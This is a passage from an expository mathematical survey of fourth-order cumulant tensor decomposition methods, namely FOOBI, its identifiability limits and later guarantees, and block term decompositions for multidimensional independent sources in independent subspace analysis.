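A matrix X has rank at most one exactly when all its 2 by 2 minors x_ij x_kl − x_il x_kj are zero. Let H₁, …, H_J be the scaled eigenvectors in matrix form, and let X = y₁H₁ + … + y_JH_J. Setting each minor of X to zero gives a quadratic equation in the coefficients y. Systems of quadratic equations are hard to solve in general, so FOOBI treats every product y_ry_s as a separate unknown m_rs, which makes the equations linear in the symmetric matrix M with entries m_rs.

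This can introduce additional solutions. If q_j is the j-th column of Q, then M = q_jq_jᵀ is a solution, and so is every linear combination of these J matrices. The method works as long as there are no other solutions.

An example with three measurements and four sources shows how this can happen. Let the columns of A be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). A combination of their squares with coefficients z₁, …, z₄ has the diagonal entries z₁ + z₄, z₂ + z₄ and z₃ + z₄, and every other entry is z₄. One of its minors is

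x₁₂x₁₃ − x₁₁x₂₃ = z₄² − (z₁ + z₄)z₄ = −z₁z₄.

Two similar minors give z₂z₄ and z₃z₄. Another is x₁₁x₂₂ − x₁₂² = z₁z₂ + z₁z₄ + z₂z₄, which reduces to z₁z₂ once the other products are zero. The products z₁z₃ and z₂z₃ follow in the same way. Setting the minors to zero therefore forces all six products of different coefficients to be zero. Of the ten products in total, only the four squares z₁², …, z₄² remain free, so the linear equations have a four-dimensional solution set, with one dimension for each source.

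FOOBI works with eigenvectors instead of the squares, which only changes coordinates by Q. In these coordinates, the solutions are the matrices M = QΔQᵀ with Δ diagonal, so the columns of Q are eigenvectors of every solution. With an exact cumulant, one solution with distinct eigenvalues would be enough to recover these columns.

An estimated cumulant rarely satisfies the equations exactly, so FOOBI takes the J directions in the space of M that come closest to satisfying them in the least-squares sense. It then applies a series of plane rotations to find the Q that makes all J matrices as close to diagonal as possible. Finally, it reshapes each column of HQ into a D by D matrix, whose best rank-one approximation gives the direction a_j.

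### How many sources the equations allow

With J sources there are J(J − 1)/2 products of different coefficients, and the minors must supply at least that many independent equations. A symmetric D by D matrix has D²(D² − 1)/12 linearly independent minors. For D = 3 this gives 6, exactly enough for the four sources in the example. For D = 10 it gives 825, so FOOBI cannot handle more than 41 sources with ten measurements, since 41 sources have 820 products and 42 have 861. The 2 by 3 coin mixture has three products and only one minor, so FOOBI fails there, as it should.

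Having enough minors does not ensure that the equations are independent. For real data, De Lathauwer and colleagues cite an algorithm that computes the limit for any given D, but their general formula is a conjecture.

### FOOBI-2

A second algorithm in the same paper, FOOBI-2, can handle more sources because it keeps the quadratic equations. It uses a different test for rank one, which checks whether X² = tr(X)X. If so, every nonzero eigenvalue of X equals the sum of all the eigenvalues, so X has at most one nonzero eigenvalue. Applying this test to the columns of HQ gives D(D + 1)/2 known matrices B for which QᵀBQ must have a zero diagonal. FOOBI-2 searches for Q by applying plane rotations that shrink these diagonal entries.

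Any orthogonal Q that passes the test exactly yields J rank-one terms that add up to the cumulant. If the decomposition is unique, these must be the true terms. FOOBI-2 therefore needs only a unique decomposition and linearly independent squares, which allows 55 sources for ten measurements. When J is above 46, the span of the squares contains extra rank-one matrices, but FOOBI-2 can still work because it also requires the terms to add up to the cumulant.

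The drawback is that FOOBI-2 has to search for Q even when the cumulant is exact, and De Lathauwer and colleagues do not prove that the search always succeeds. (The subspace power method, which a later section describes, also searches the span of the squares by iteration.)

### Simulations and sixth-order methods

De Lathauwer and colleagues tested FOOBI and FOOBI-2 on simulated radio signals. Four antennas arranged in a circle received signals from five or six sources, plus Gaussian noise. Each source took one of four complex values with equal probability. With 5,000 samples and 100 runs per setting, FOOBI and FOOBI-2 had practically the same error, and BIRTH, an earlier method that uses the sixth-order cumulant, was less accurate. A general joint-diagonalisation algorithm that used the same fourth-order statistics failed to estimate the mixture reliably, so accuracy depended on the algorithm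 as well as the order of the cumulant.

BIRTH also required about 40 times as much computation, more than 90% of which went into estimating the sixth cumulant. For FOOBI, the share used to estimate the cumulant rose from about 10% with 200 samples to 70% with 5,000.

BIRTH did better when two columns of the mixing matrix nearly coincided, because it works with third powers of the directions, which are further apart than their squares. For example, if two unit vectors have an inner product of 0.95, the inner product is about 0.90 for their squares and about 0.86 for their third powers. The sixth cumulant may therefore be worth using, despite the extra computation, when an analyst expects nearly parallel directions.

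With three antennas and five sources, the number of sources was above FOOBI's limit. FOOBI-2 still worked, and it was more accurate than BIRTH.

The largest test had 18 channels and 25 sources. De Lathauwer and colleagues computed the cumulant from its formula, added noise to it, and ran FOOBI on the result. This tests the decomposition but not the estimation of a cumulant from samples. They also replaced badly conditioned mixtures, and 25 sources is far below the maximum found by counting for 18 channels, so the experiment is weak evidence about performance near that limit.

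Later sixth-order methods also use the order of the samples in time. *Blind underdetermined mixture identification by joint canonical decomposition of HO cumulants* (Karfoul, Albera and Birot, 2010) combines sixth cumulants taken at several time lags. Each lag gives a matrix with the same third powers of the columns but different weights, and jointly diagonalising these matrices recovers the third powers. The algebraic version needs the third powers to be linearly independent, which for ten real measurements would allow up to 220 sources. It also needs at least as many lags as sources, and lagged cumulants that differ enough between sources. If successive samples are independent, the lagged cumulants are zero and the lags add no information.

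### A false lemma

The proof that FOOBI works for generic mixtures contained an error that went unnoticed for years. It relied on a lemma from De Lathauwer (2006), and Johnston, Lovitz and Vijayaraghavan (2023) found a counterexample to that lemma in *Computing linear sections of varieties*.

The lemma concerns a fixed subspace W of the n by n matrices and R generic vectors v₁, …, v_R, where R is at most n + 1. The products v_iv_jᵀ with i < j span a second subspace, of dimension R(R − 1)/2. According to the lemma, the two subspaces share only the zero matrix whenever their dimensions add up to at most n². The second subspace is not generic, because it is spanned by products of a few vectors, so the lemma does not follow from the corresponding fact about generic subspaces.

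For the counterexample, let n = R = 4. Let U be a three-dimensional subspace of the four-dimensional space, and let W be the span of all products uwᵀ with u and w in U. Then W has dimension 9 and the products v_iv_jᵀ span 6 dimensions, for a total of 15, which is less than 16. Any plane in four dimensions meets U in at least a line, so the plane spanned by v₁ and v₂ contains a nonzero vector u₁ of U, and the plane spanned by v₃ and v₄ contains a nonzero vector u₂ of U. The matrix u₁u₂ᵀ belongs to W and is also a combination of v₁v₃ᵀ, v₁v₄ᵀ, v₂v₃ᵀ and v₂v₄ᵀ. Therefore W overlaps the span of the products v_iv_jᵀ for every choice of the four vectors.

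The error affects the guarantee and not the algorithm, which Johnston and colleagues consider correct. They also prove a new guarantee. For generic directions, a FOOBI-type algorithm recovers the decomposition of the exact fourth cumulant in polynomial time if

J ≤ D(D − 1)/6.

For ten measurements this gives 15 sources, compared with the 41 that counting allows. The new proof gives the lower number because, for each source, it counts the products of a_ja_jᵀ with all 55 dimensions of the symmetric matrices, although only the products with the other sources' squares matter. The 825 independent minors therefore cover only 825/55 = 15 sources. This is a limit of the proof, and FOOBI can succeed with well over 15 sources.

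### Finding points of a variety in a subspace

Johnston and colleagues obtain their guarantee from a more general method for finding all points of a variety that lie in a given linear subspace. A variety is the set of common zeros of some polynomials. Here the polynomials are homogeneous of the same degree d, so the variety contains every multiple of each of its points. For FOOBI, the subspace is the span of the eigenvectors, the polynomials are the 2 by 2 minors, and the variety consists of the rank-one matrices.

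The method replaces an unknown point v with its power v^⊗d, which turns a polynomial equation of degree d in v into a linear equation in v^⊗d. Linear algebra can then find every symmetric tensor of order d built from the subspace that satisfies all the equations. If the only such tensor is zero, the subspace contains no nonzero point of the variety. Otherwise, the algorithm tries to show that the solutions are exactly the linear combinations of some powers v₁^⊗d, …, v_s^⊗d, where v₁, …, v_s are linearly independent. If it succeeds, v₁, …, v_s are, up to scale, the only nonzero points of the variety in the subspace. If not, it reports failure.

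The algorithm finds these powers by simultaneous diagonalisation, the oldest efficient method for decomposing tensors. The method applies to a third-order tensor that is a sum of terms u_j ⊗ v_j ⊗ w_j, where the v_j are linearly independent, as are the w_j, and no two u_j are collinear. It sums the tensor's slices along the first mode with random weights f, then again with random weights g. Both sums have the form VΔWᵀ, where the columns of V and W are the v_j and w_j, and Δ is diagonal with entries fᵀu_j or gᵀu_j. Multiplying the first sum by the pseudoinverse of the second gives a matrix with eigenvectors v_j and eigenvalues fᵀu_j/gᵀu_j, which are distinct for almost all weights.

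When the algorithm does return an answer, it also proves that no other solutions exist, so the decomposition of the cumulant is unique by the span argument of the previous section. For a particular mixing matrix with ten rows, FOOBI's equations can prove uniqueness in this way if they are independent. A counting argument allows them to be independent for up to 41 directions, compared with a limit of 25 for the test of Chiantini and colleagues.

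The general theorem also allows subspaces spanned partly by elements other than the points of interest. For D₁ by D₂ matrices, the subspace can have dimension up to (D₁ − 1)(D₂ − 1)/4 and be spanned by some generic rank-one matrices and some generic matrices of any rank. The algorithm recovers exactly the rank-one matrices. In quantum information theory, where rank-one matrices represent unentangled states of two systems, the same procedure can certify that a subspace contains only entangled states. Another corollary replaces rank one with rank at most r, which is relevant to block terms.

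### Why a hard problem is usually easy

Finding a rank-one matrix in an arbitrary subspace is NP-hard, as is finding the rank of an arbitrary tensor. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance. NP-hardness does not determine how common the hard instances are, and for small enough J they can all lie in a set of measure zero.

FOOBI fails if its linear equations have unwanted solutions, which happens when certain determinants are all zero. These determinants are polynomials in the entries of A, so if one of them is nonzero for a single matrix, it is nonzero for almost every matrix of that size. The example with three measurements and four sources therefore proves that FOOBI works for almost every 3 by 4 mixing matrix when the cumulant is exact. For any other fixed size, one successful example in exact arithmetic would prove the same. Proving it for every D this way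 would require an example for every D. Johnston and colleagues do not know how to construct these, so they use a different argument.

A generic guarantee can be of little use near the exceptional set, where the determinants are nonzero but tiny and a small error in the cumulant can produce a large error in the directions. The guarantee of Johnston and colleagues also does not cover rounding errors. In *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings*, Kothari, Moitra and Wein (2024) point out that this algorithm still lacks a full robustness analysis, although other researchers have analysed how noise affects some variants of FOOBI.

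Better algorithms will probably not close the gap to the uniqueness limit. That limit grows like D³/24, whereas every limit on FOOBI and FOOBI-2 grows like D². Kothari and colleagues cite evidence that the number of directions an efficient algorithm can recover from a fourth-order tensor grows no faster than D², even when the directions are random, which is easier than the generic case. The evidence is a lower bound for algorithms based on low-degree polynomials, so it does not rule out other kinds of algorithms.

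### Later improvements

Shi, Lindberg and Kileel (2025), in *Efficient Tensor Decomposition via Moment Matrix Extension*, prove a guarantee that is better than D(D − 1)/6 when D is small. They rescale each direction so that its first coordinate is 1. The remaining D − 1 coordinates of each direction give a point, and the entries of the tensor become weighted moments of these J points, up to degree four. If the fifth-degree moments were also known, one could compute the points from the eigenvectors of certain matrices of moments. The method therefore solves for the fifth-degree moments, using linear and quadratic conditions on them that must hold for any set of J points.

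Shi and colleagues prove that the linear conditions are enough for up to 2D − 1 generic directions when D is at least 4. With ten measurements, this allows 19 directions instead of 15. With four, the method handles seven directions, which is also the uniqueness limit. The quadratic bound of Johnston and colleagues is larger when D is 13 or more.

Shi and colleagues conjecture that the linear conditions remain sufficient for a number of directions that grows like D², with a larger leading coefficient than in existing guarantees. They prove the conjecture with computer assistance for D from 3 to 18. For ten measurements and 40 directions, their formulas still give more linear equations (1,050) than unknowns (881).

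The table collects the limits for an exact fourth cumulant and generic directions.

| Number of directions | D = 10 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Proved for FOOBI-type algorithms (Johnston and colleagues) | 15 | 1,650 |
| Proved for moment matrix extension (Shi and colleagues) | 19 | 199 |
| Upper limit for FOOBI, by counting equations | 41 | 4,082 |
| Upper limit for FOOBI-2, from independent squares | 55 | 5,050 |
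| Unique decomposition | 71 | 44,212 |

Third-order tensors are harder for algorithms, because flattening a D by D by D tensor in the usual way gives a matrix of rank at most D. Kothari and colleagues get past this limit with Koszul–Young flattenings, which mathematicians first used to prove lower bounds on the cost of matrix multiplication. In the smallest case, one takes three slices T₁, T₂ and T₃ of the tensor and arranges them in a 3D by 3D matrix with the block rows

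(0, T₃, −T₂), (−T₃, 0, T₁), (T₂, −T₁, 0).

A term a ⊗ b ⊗ c contributes a rank-two matrix, because the signs follow the pattern of a cross product with the first three entries of a. The whole matrix can have rank 3D, so it can include up to 3D/2 terms. Larger versions use more slices and raise this limit toward 2D. The algorithm decomposes the tensor by extracting a set of rank-one matrices from the column space with the method of Johnston and colleagues.

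But the matrix grows quickly with the number of slices. For D = 100, five slices give a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, and the theorem of Kothari and colleagues guarantees that it reveals the number of terms up to 115. Twenty slices raise the guarantee to 160, but the matrix has more than 18 million rows. Kothari and colleagues also prove that no flattening of this type can handle more than 2D terms if each term must add a fixed amount to the rank.

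These results apply only indirectly to third cumulants, because the theorem assumes that the three vectors in each term are generic and unrelated, whereas in a cumulant all three equal a_j.

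## Writing a multidimensional source as a block of the cumulant

FOOBI and the related methods estimate one direction per source. A source with several dependent components enters the measurements along a subspace, and its contribution to the cumulant usually has rank above one, but that contribution is still just a small tensor, with L_k entries per mode, that the matrix A_k maps into D dimensions.

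### The block form

Start from x = A₁s₁ + … + A_R s_R with independent groups s_k. Cumulants add over independent terms, so κ₄(x) is the sum of the cumulants of the vectors A_ks_k. By multilinearity, the (i, j, k, l) entry of the cumulant of one such vector As, with the group index dropped, is the sum over all p, q, r and t of

A_ip A_jq A_kr A_lt κ₄(s)_pqrt.

Write this operation as A • C, where C = κ₄(s) is the core. Then

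κ₄(x) = A₁ • C₁ + A₂ • C₂ + … + A_R • C_R.

This is a block term decomposition, and the same formula holds at every order. *A Blind Block Term Decomposition of High Order Tensors* (Cai and Li, 2021) uses it for grouped sources with added Gaussian noise. For a scalar source, the core is the single number κ₄(s), and the term reduces to κ₄(s)a^⊗4. For a two-dimensional source, the core has five distinct entries, however many measurements there are.

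If we fix all but one index of the term A_k • C_k, we get a vector in the column space of A_k. These vectors span the column space, so the block has multilinear rank (L_k, L_k, L_k, L_k), unless some direction of the source has no effect on the core. We cannot detect such a direction from the fourth-order cumulant, just as we cannot detect the sparse source with p = 1/3.

The rank of the flattened cumulant does not determine the number of groups. A block with L_k dimensions adds at most L_k(L_k + 1)/2 to this rank, which is 3 for a plane. Three generic planes in four measurements can therefore give rank 9, but so can nine single directions. FOOBI counts scalar sources by counting nonzero eigenvalues, so its count does not give the number of groups when the sources are vectors.

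### What a block leaves open

The blocks have the same ambiguities as the vector sources, in the order of the groups and the basis within each. Replacing A_k by A_kM and C_k by M⁻¹ • C_k leaves the block unchanged. Lahat and Jutten (2019), in *Joint Independent Subspace Analysis*, point out that the contribution A_ks_k, like the column space of A_k, does not depend on the choice of basis. In an overcomplete mixture, however, only the column space can be recovered.

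Choosing a basis in which the components of s_k are uncorrelated and have variance one reduces the freedom to rotations and reflections within the group. For a plane, that still leaves an arbitrary angle. To compare two estimates of a group, one should therefore compare the subspaces, for example through their projection matrices, because the columns can differ even when both estimates are perfect.

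### A source on a circle

Let s = (cos θ, sin θ) with θ uniform, so that the source lies on the unit circle. For any vector u, the scalar uᵀs has the same distribution as |u| cos θ. The second and fourth moments of cos θ are 1/2 and 3/8, so

κ₄(uᵀs) = (3/8 − 3/4)|u|⁴ = −(3/8)(u₁² + u₂²)².

The coefficients of this polynomial give the core: κ₁₁₁₁ and κ₂₂₂₂ are −3/8, κ₁₁₂₂ is −1/8, and κ₁₁₁₂ and κ₁₂₂₂ are zero.

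Three scalar sources can produce exactly the same tensor. For every angle φ,

cos⁴φ + cos⁴(φ + 60°) + cos⁴(φ + 120°) = 9/8.

Three independent sources along lines 60 degrees apart, each with fourth cumulant −1/3, have a total fourth cumulant at u of −(1/3)(9/8)|u|⁴ = −(3/8)|u|⁴. This depends only on the length of u, so we can turn the three lines together by any angle without changing the total.

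The coins with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are an example. In whitened coordinates, they lie along lines 60 degrees apart and have the fourth cumulant −(u₁² + u₂²)². A circle of radius 1.28 has the same fourth cumulant, and adding independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.18 in each direction to the circle makes the covariances match too. We therefore cannot distinguish the three coins from one noisy circle using only the covariance and fourth cumulant.

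The noise is necessary. For a variable with mean zero, the covariance and fourth cumulant together determine the averages of |x|² and |x|⁴. On the unit circle both averages are 1, which is possible only if |x| is constant. Matching the fourth cumulant takes at least three lines, and the sum of three independent scalar sources along different lines cannot stay on a circle. But this test requires the covariance of the circular source alone, and in a larger mixture the analyst sees only the total covariance of all the sources and the noise.

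The fourth-order cumulant determines the plane. The flattened core maps a 2 by 2 matrix M to −(1/8)(tr(M)I + 2M), and its outputs include every symmetric 2 by 2 matrix. In D dimensions, the outputs of the block therefore include uuᵀ for every u in the plane and for no u outside it. A search for rank-one matrices among these outputs finds a continuum of solutions uuᵀ, whose vectors u make up the plane. FOOBI is designed for isolated solutions, so it fails here.

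Ribot and colleagues prove that every symmetric tensor of order three or more, not only the circle's cumulant, is the cumulant of some mixture of independent scalar sources. They write the tensor as a weighted sum of d-th powers of vectors and assign each vector a source whose d-th cumulant equals its weight. Such a source always exists, because any real number is the d-th cumulant of some variable when d is at least three. So no single cumulant can prove that a source is multidimensional. The evidence has to come from the arrangement of the directions. Three unrelated sources in ten measurements would almost never have coplanar directions, so a single planar source is a simpler explanation when the directions are coplanar, though not the only one.

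### What higher orders add

The sixth cumulant of a symmetric variable with moments m₂, m₄ and m₆ is m₆ − 15m₄m₂ + 30m₂³. For the circle this gives

κ₆(uᵀs) = (5/16 − 45/16 + 60/16)|u|⁶ = (5/4)(u₁² + u₂²)³.

Three equally spaced lines with a common sixth cumulant c give instead

(3c/32)(10 + cos 6φ)|u|⁶,

which varies by a ratio of 11 to 9 as u turns. Choosing other angles or weights does not help. In two dimensions, the sixth cumulant flattens into a 4 by 4 matrix that acts on symmetric third-order tensors. For the circle this matrix has rank 4, and each line contributes only rank 1, so any match needs at least four lines.

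Four lines are enough. If they are 45 degrees apart and each source has fourth cumulant −1/4 and sixth cumulant 1, they reproduce both cumulants of the circle. The same rank argument applies at every even order:

| Order | Cumulant of the circle along a unit vector | Fewest scalar sources that match it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | −3/8 | 3 |
| 6 | 5/4 | 4 |
| 8 | −1155/128 | 5 |

All the even cumulants of the circle are nonzero, so no finite set of independent scalar sources can match its cumulants at every order. In practice, however, an analyst must estimate a cumulant two orders higher to rule out each additional line.

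### Why groups must be irreducible

Independence between groups does not determine the grouping. With three independent scalar sources, we can group the first two or the last two. Both groupings fit the model, but they give different planes. Putting all the sources in a single group also always fits, but it gives no information about how to separate them.

In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, Theis removes this freedom by requiring each group to be irreducible. A random vector is irreducible if no invertible linear map splits it into two independent parts.

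A group of components can be dependent and still be reducible. For example, the two coordinates of a point drawn uniformly from a square are independent if the axes are parallel to the sides. After a 45-degree rotation they are dependent, since when one coordinate is large the other must be small. The source is still reducible, because rotating it back makes the coordinates independent again.

The circle is irreducible. Its covariance is a multiple of the identity, so any independent parts would lie along perpendicular axes. Their independence would require κ₁₁₂₂ = 0, but κ₁₁₂₂ is −1/8 for every pair of perpendicular axes.

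Garrote-López and Stephenson (2024), in *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis*, give an example of what goes wrong with reducible groups. They divide four whitened coordinates into two pairs and choose a third cumulant with no mixed entries between the pairs. A certain orthogonal matrix mixes the pairs but leaves all those entries at zero. This happens because each pair's core, written as a polynomial, is a sum of two cubes along perpendicular lines. The tensor therefore consists of four single directions, and the orthogonal matrix pairs them up differently.

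An irreducible group can also look reducible at a particular order. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent fair ±1 coins and let s₃ = s₁s₂. The four possible values of (s₁, s₂, s₃) are the corners of a tetrahedron. If the source could be split into independent parts, its values would form a product of two smaller sets, and four such points would lie in a plane. The corners of a tetrahedron do not, so the source is irreducible. Yet its fourth cumulant is the same as for three independent coins, with −2 on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, so an analyst who used only that cumulant would report three independent sources. The dependence appears at order three, where κ₁₂₃ = 1.

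### Uniqueness without overcompleteness

If the dimensions of the groups add up to at most D and the columns of all the A_k together are linearly independent, irreducibility makes the grouping unique. *Multidimensional independent component analysis* (Cardoso, 1998) introduced the model, but according to Theis it gave no identifiability results. The first uniqueness proofs covered groups of equal size, and Theis then sketched a proof without this restriction. *Independent Subspace Analysis Is Unique, Given Irreducibility* (Gutch and Theis, 2007) developed the argument. *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* (Gutch and Theis, 2012) proves that any random vector with finite covariance has only one decomposition into irreducible independent parts, up to the unavoidable ambiguities. The data therefore determine the number of groups, their dimensions and the subspaces.

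Gaussian sources are the one complication. One can still rotate them into each other, but the subspace that they span together is unique.

We can see why uniqueness holds from a single cumulant of order three or more. We whiten the data so that the columns of all the A_k together are orthonormal, and work only in the space they span. As a polynomial in t, the cumulant is a sum of polynomials f_k(u_k), one per group, where u_k = A_kᵀt. Let M_k(u_k) be the matrix of second derivatives of f_k.

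Now suppose that another grouping also fits, let W be one of its subspaces, and let P be the orthogonal projection onto W. The cumulant has no mixed terms between W and its complement, so P commutes with the second-derivative matrix of the whole polynomial at every t. If P_jk is the part of P that maps group k into group j, this means

M_j(u_j)P_jk = P_jk M_k(u_k).

Because the columns are orthonormal, we can vary u_j while holding u_k at zero. At order three or more, M_k(0) = 0 and the right side is zero, so f_j does not depend on the directions given by the columns of P_jk. If f_j depends on every direction of its group, P_jk is zero whenever j and k differ. W therefore consists of pieces of the original groups, and if no core splits along perpendicular subspaces, those pieces must be whole groups. An overcomplete mixing matrix cannot have orthonormal columns, so the first step fails, and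 proving that overcomplete blocks are unique requires other tools.

Garrote-López and Stephenson also use second derivatives in their theorem for a single cumulant. They assume a generic core and a whitened mixing matrix in which each block is zero or has full rank. The projection argument works without the rank condition but requires cores that do not split.

Whitening uses the covariance, which includes any Gaussian noise. Cai and Li avoid whitening by working with the tensor alone. They do not assume that the block sizes are known, and look for the decomposition with the most blocks. That decomposition is unique when the block sizes add up to no more than the multilinear rank of the tensor. For a fourth cumulant, this condition again excludes overcomplete mixtures.

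### Ordinary ICA on grouped sources

An analyst who doesn't know that some sources are multidimensional may run ordinary ICA. Theis tried this on a mixture of a two-dimensional and a one-dimensional irreducible source, using three standard algorithms and 100 runs. None of them recovered the original mixing matrix, as expected, because only the plane spanned by the two-dimensional source's columns is determined, not the columns themselves. But two of the algorithms, JADE and Extended Infomax, found the correct subspaces once the columns of their estimated matrices were suitably grouped.

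JADE applies the flattened fourth cumulant to many matrices and rotates the whitened data to make all the outputs as diagonal as possible. With grouped sources, the correct rotation makes the outputs block diagonal. Theis proves that such a rotation is a local optimum of JADE's criterion if it also makes each block as diagonal as possible. This explains why JADE can succeed but doesn't guarantee that it will, because there may be other local optima.

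Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, prove a stronger statement for ICA methods that minimise the sum of the entropies of the estimated components. Let H denote entropy. The best ICA solution contains the correct subspaces if, within each group,

H(w₁s₁ + … + w_Ls_L) ≥ w₁²H(s₁) + … + w_L²H(s_L)

for all weights whose squares add up to one. Spherically symmetric sources satisfy this, because every unit combination has the same entropy. So do two-dimensional sources whose distribution is unchanged by a 90-degree turn. For such sources one can run ICA first and then sort the columns into groups, though the theorem assumes square, invertible mixing.

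### Several linked datasets

Properties other than non-Gaussianity can also make groups identifiable. Lahat and Jutten study several datasets at once, each with its own invertible mixing matrix. The sources are Gaussian with independent samples, so no dataset is identifiable by itself. The datasets are linked because group i in one may be correlated with group i in another, while different groups are independent both within and across datasets. The analyst then has a covariance matrix for each dataset and a cross-covariance matrix for each pair.

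Let S_i^[k,l] be the cross-covariance of group i between datasets k and l. If all these matrices are invertible and each group has the same dimension in every dataset, identification fails only when two groups i and j of equal dimension satisfy

S_j^[k,l] = Ψ^[k] S_i^[k,l] (Ψ^[l])ᵀ

for all k and l, with one invertible matrix Ψ^[k] per dataset. In that case, a change of basis makes the statistics of the two groups identical, and one can rotate the groups into each other. Groups of different dimensions never cause this problem.

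Irreducibility now refers to all the datasets together. With only two, one can always find bases that diagonalise all the covariances and cross-covariances, so every group splits into scalars. Groups of two or more dimensions are therefore meaningful only with at least three datasets. This kind of failure is possible because covariances are fixed numbers and can coincide. A non-Gaussian cumulant avoids it because, in the projection argument, M_j and M_k depend on separate variables and cannot match at every point unless both vanish.

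### Weaker substitutes for independence

ISA leaves the directions within an irreducible group undetermined. These directions can still be meaningful if the components satisfy some condition weaker than independence. For example, let s_i = σε_i, where the ε_i are independent with mean zero and σ is a positive random scale common to all of them. When one component is large in magnitude, the others tend to be too, so the components are dependent. ISA therefore generally treats them as one group, even though each ε_i corresponds to a definite axis.

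Ribot and colleagues show how far one can weaken independence in this way. They require pairwise mean independence, which means that knowing one component does not change the expected value of any other, though it may change the variance. The common-scale model satisfies this condition because the sign and size of ε_i remain unpredictable. The condition requires every cumulant entry of the form κ_ijj…j with i ≠ j to be zero. With ten sources and order four, independence allows only 10 of the 715 distinct entries to be nonzero, while pairwise mean independence allows 625.

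They prove that an invertible mixing matrix is identifiable, up to the scale and order of its columns, for sufficiently general sources of this kind. They also prove that the condition cannot be relaxed, because if even one source's mean can depend on one other source, no single cumulant of order three or more generically determines the mixing matrix.

We can see why with two sources. On the unit circle, the polynomial of a cumulant has a maximum and a minimum, and the entry that measures the slope is zero at both. Pairwise mean independence requires the slope to be zero at both perpendicular axes, which happens only for special polynomials and special rotations. If we remove one condition, the slope has to be zero at only one axis. That axis can be at the maximum or the minimum, which generically are not perpendicular, so there are at least two different solutions.

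"Sufficiently general" is a stronger requirement here than in ICA. From the third cumulant, the sources are identifiable if and only if at most one has a third cumulant of zero. From the fourth cumulant of whitened sources, the sources must all have different fourth cumulants. If two of them are equal, the pair has a core of the form

α(u₁⁴ + u₂⁴) + 6βu₁²u₂²,

and a 45-degree turn gives another core of the same form. Sources with identical distributions are therefore a problem at order four under this weaker assumption, though not under full independence.

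The circle satisfies pairwise mean independence for every choice of perpendicular axes, because sin θ is equally likely to be positive or negative given cos θ. The condition therefore does not single out any axes, which is correct because the circle has no preferred ones. If the ε_i in the common-scale model are Gaussian with equal variances, the source is spherically symmetric and also has no preferred axes.

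A cumulant of a single order can identify the mixing matrix even when the sources are strongly dependent. In one example from Ribot and colleagues, s₁ is a standard Gaussian and s₂ = (s₁² − 1)/√2, so s₁ determines s₂. The pair is not mean independent, but its fourth cumulant has the required zeros, and the diagonal entries, 0 and 12, are different. The fourth cumulant therefore identifies the mixing matrix.

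For estimation, Ribot and colleagues whiten the data and search for the rotation that minimises the sum of the squared entries κ_ijjj. In their simulations, imposing full independence on sources that lacked it could make the estimates worse, while imposing only pairwise mean independence gave more stable results. This is partly because, under pairwise mean independence, the correct axes are still a stationary point of the usual ICA criterion but need not be its maximum.

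Garrote-López and Stephenson combine the two ideas by keeping independence between groups and requiring the core of each group to stay the same when any component changes sign. The individual columns within each group are then identifiable up to order and sign, given a further condition that distinguishes the components and their rank assumption on the mixing matrix. All these results on weaker independence assume an invertible mixing matrix, so they do not cover overcomplete mixtures.

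### Cumulant tensors and data tensors

Researchers also apply block term decompositions directly to data tensors, where the results have a different meaning. A data tensor holds the measurements themselves, for example with one index for the sensor, one for the time and one for the trial. In the mixing model, the data form a matrix with one row per measurement and one column per sample. De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle, in *An introduction to independent component analysis*, describe ICA as a way to decompose such a matrix uniquely, using independence to determine the rotation that principal component analysis leaves open. The cumulant's additional modes come from multiplying measurements together and averaging over samples.

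If the groups are independent and mix linearly, their cumulant is a sum of blocks by construction. A data tensor need not be, so the analyst must have some other reason to expect blocks, such as a source whose spatial pattern stays the same over trials. Cai and Li show that block structure is a strong requirement when the block sizes add up to the size of the tensor. Splitting a 10 by 10 by 10 by 10 tensor into more than one block requires a nontrivial solution to 30,000 linear equations in 400 unknowns, and for an arbitrary tensor there is none. With enough additional terms, any tensor has a decomposition, but then we learn nothing about the data from the fact that one exists.

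A cumulant block occupies the same subspace in every mode, while a block of a data tensor can have one subspace for sensors, another for times and a third for trials. Gaussian noise adds to the entries of a data tensor but not to those of the exact fourth cumulant. More samples make the estimate of a cumulant more accurate without changing its size, whereas they usually lengthen one mode of a data tensor.

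A data-tensor decomposition can be unique even if the sources are strongly dependent, because its uniqueness comes from how the patterns vary across modes. Recovering blocks from a data tensor is therefore not evidence that the corresponding sources are independent.

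## Checking whether a block term decomposition is unique

When the dimensions of the groups sum to at most D, irreducibility makes the subspaces unique. Overcomplete mixtures need other arguments, which leave larger gaps than the arguments for single directions do. With ten measurements, the fourth cumulant has enough entries for at most 34 planes, methods that use the flattened cumulant can handle at most 18, and an argument below proves uniqueness for ten. Most of the published theorems concern a simpler kind of block, which comes from covariances rather than cumulants.

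### Blocks made of a matrix and a vector

A third-order term has multilinear rank (L, M, N) if it occupies L dimensions in its first mode, M in its second and N in its third. It consists of an L by M by N core that three matrices map into the larger space. A term of rank (L, L, 1) has a single vector w in its third mode, so we can write it as E ⊗ w, where E is a matrix of rank L. If we fix the third index, the slice is a multiple of E.

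Covariances can produce such terms. Suppose an analyst measures the covariance of x under several conditions, and each group becomes stronger or weaker between conditions without any other change in its covariance. If the groups are uncorrelated, the covariance in condition c is

w₁(c)E₁ + w₂(c)E₂ + … + w_R(c)E_R,

where E_r = A_r Cov(s_r) A_rᵀ. Stacking these matrices gives a tensor with one (L_r, L_r, 1) term per group. The sources may be Gaussian here. Noise does contribute to a covariance, but if it is the same in every condition, subtracting one condition from all the others removes it.

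*On Uniqueness and Computation of the Decomposition of a Tensor* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2018) restates De Lathauwer's basic theorem for these terms. Each matrix factors as E_r = B_rC_rᵀ, where B_r and C_r have L_r columns. The decomposition is unique if no two of the vectors w_r are collinear, the columns of all the B_r together are linearly independent, and so are the columns of all the C_r.

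The proof again uses simultaneous diagonalisation, but each group now has a single eigenvalue, repeated L_r times, whose eigenvectors span the column space of B_r. The group sizes are the multiplicities of these eigenvalues, so the analyst doesn't need to know them in advance.

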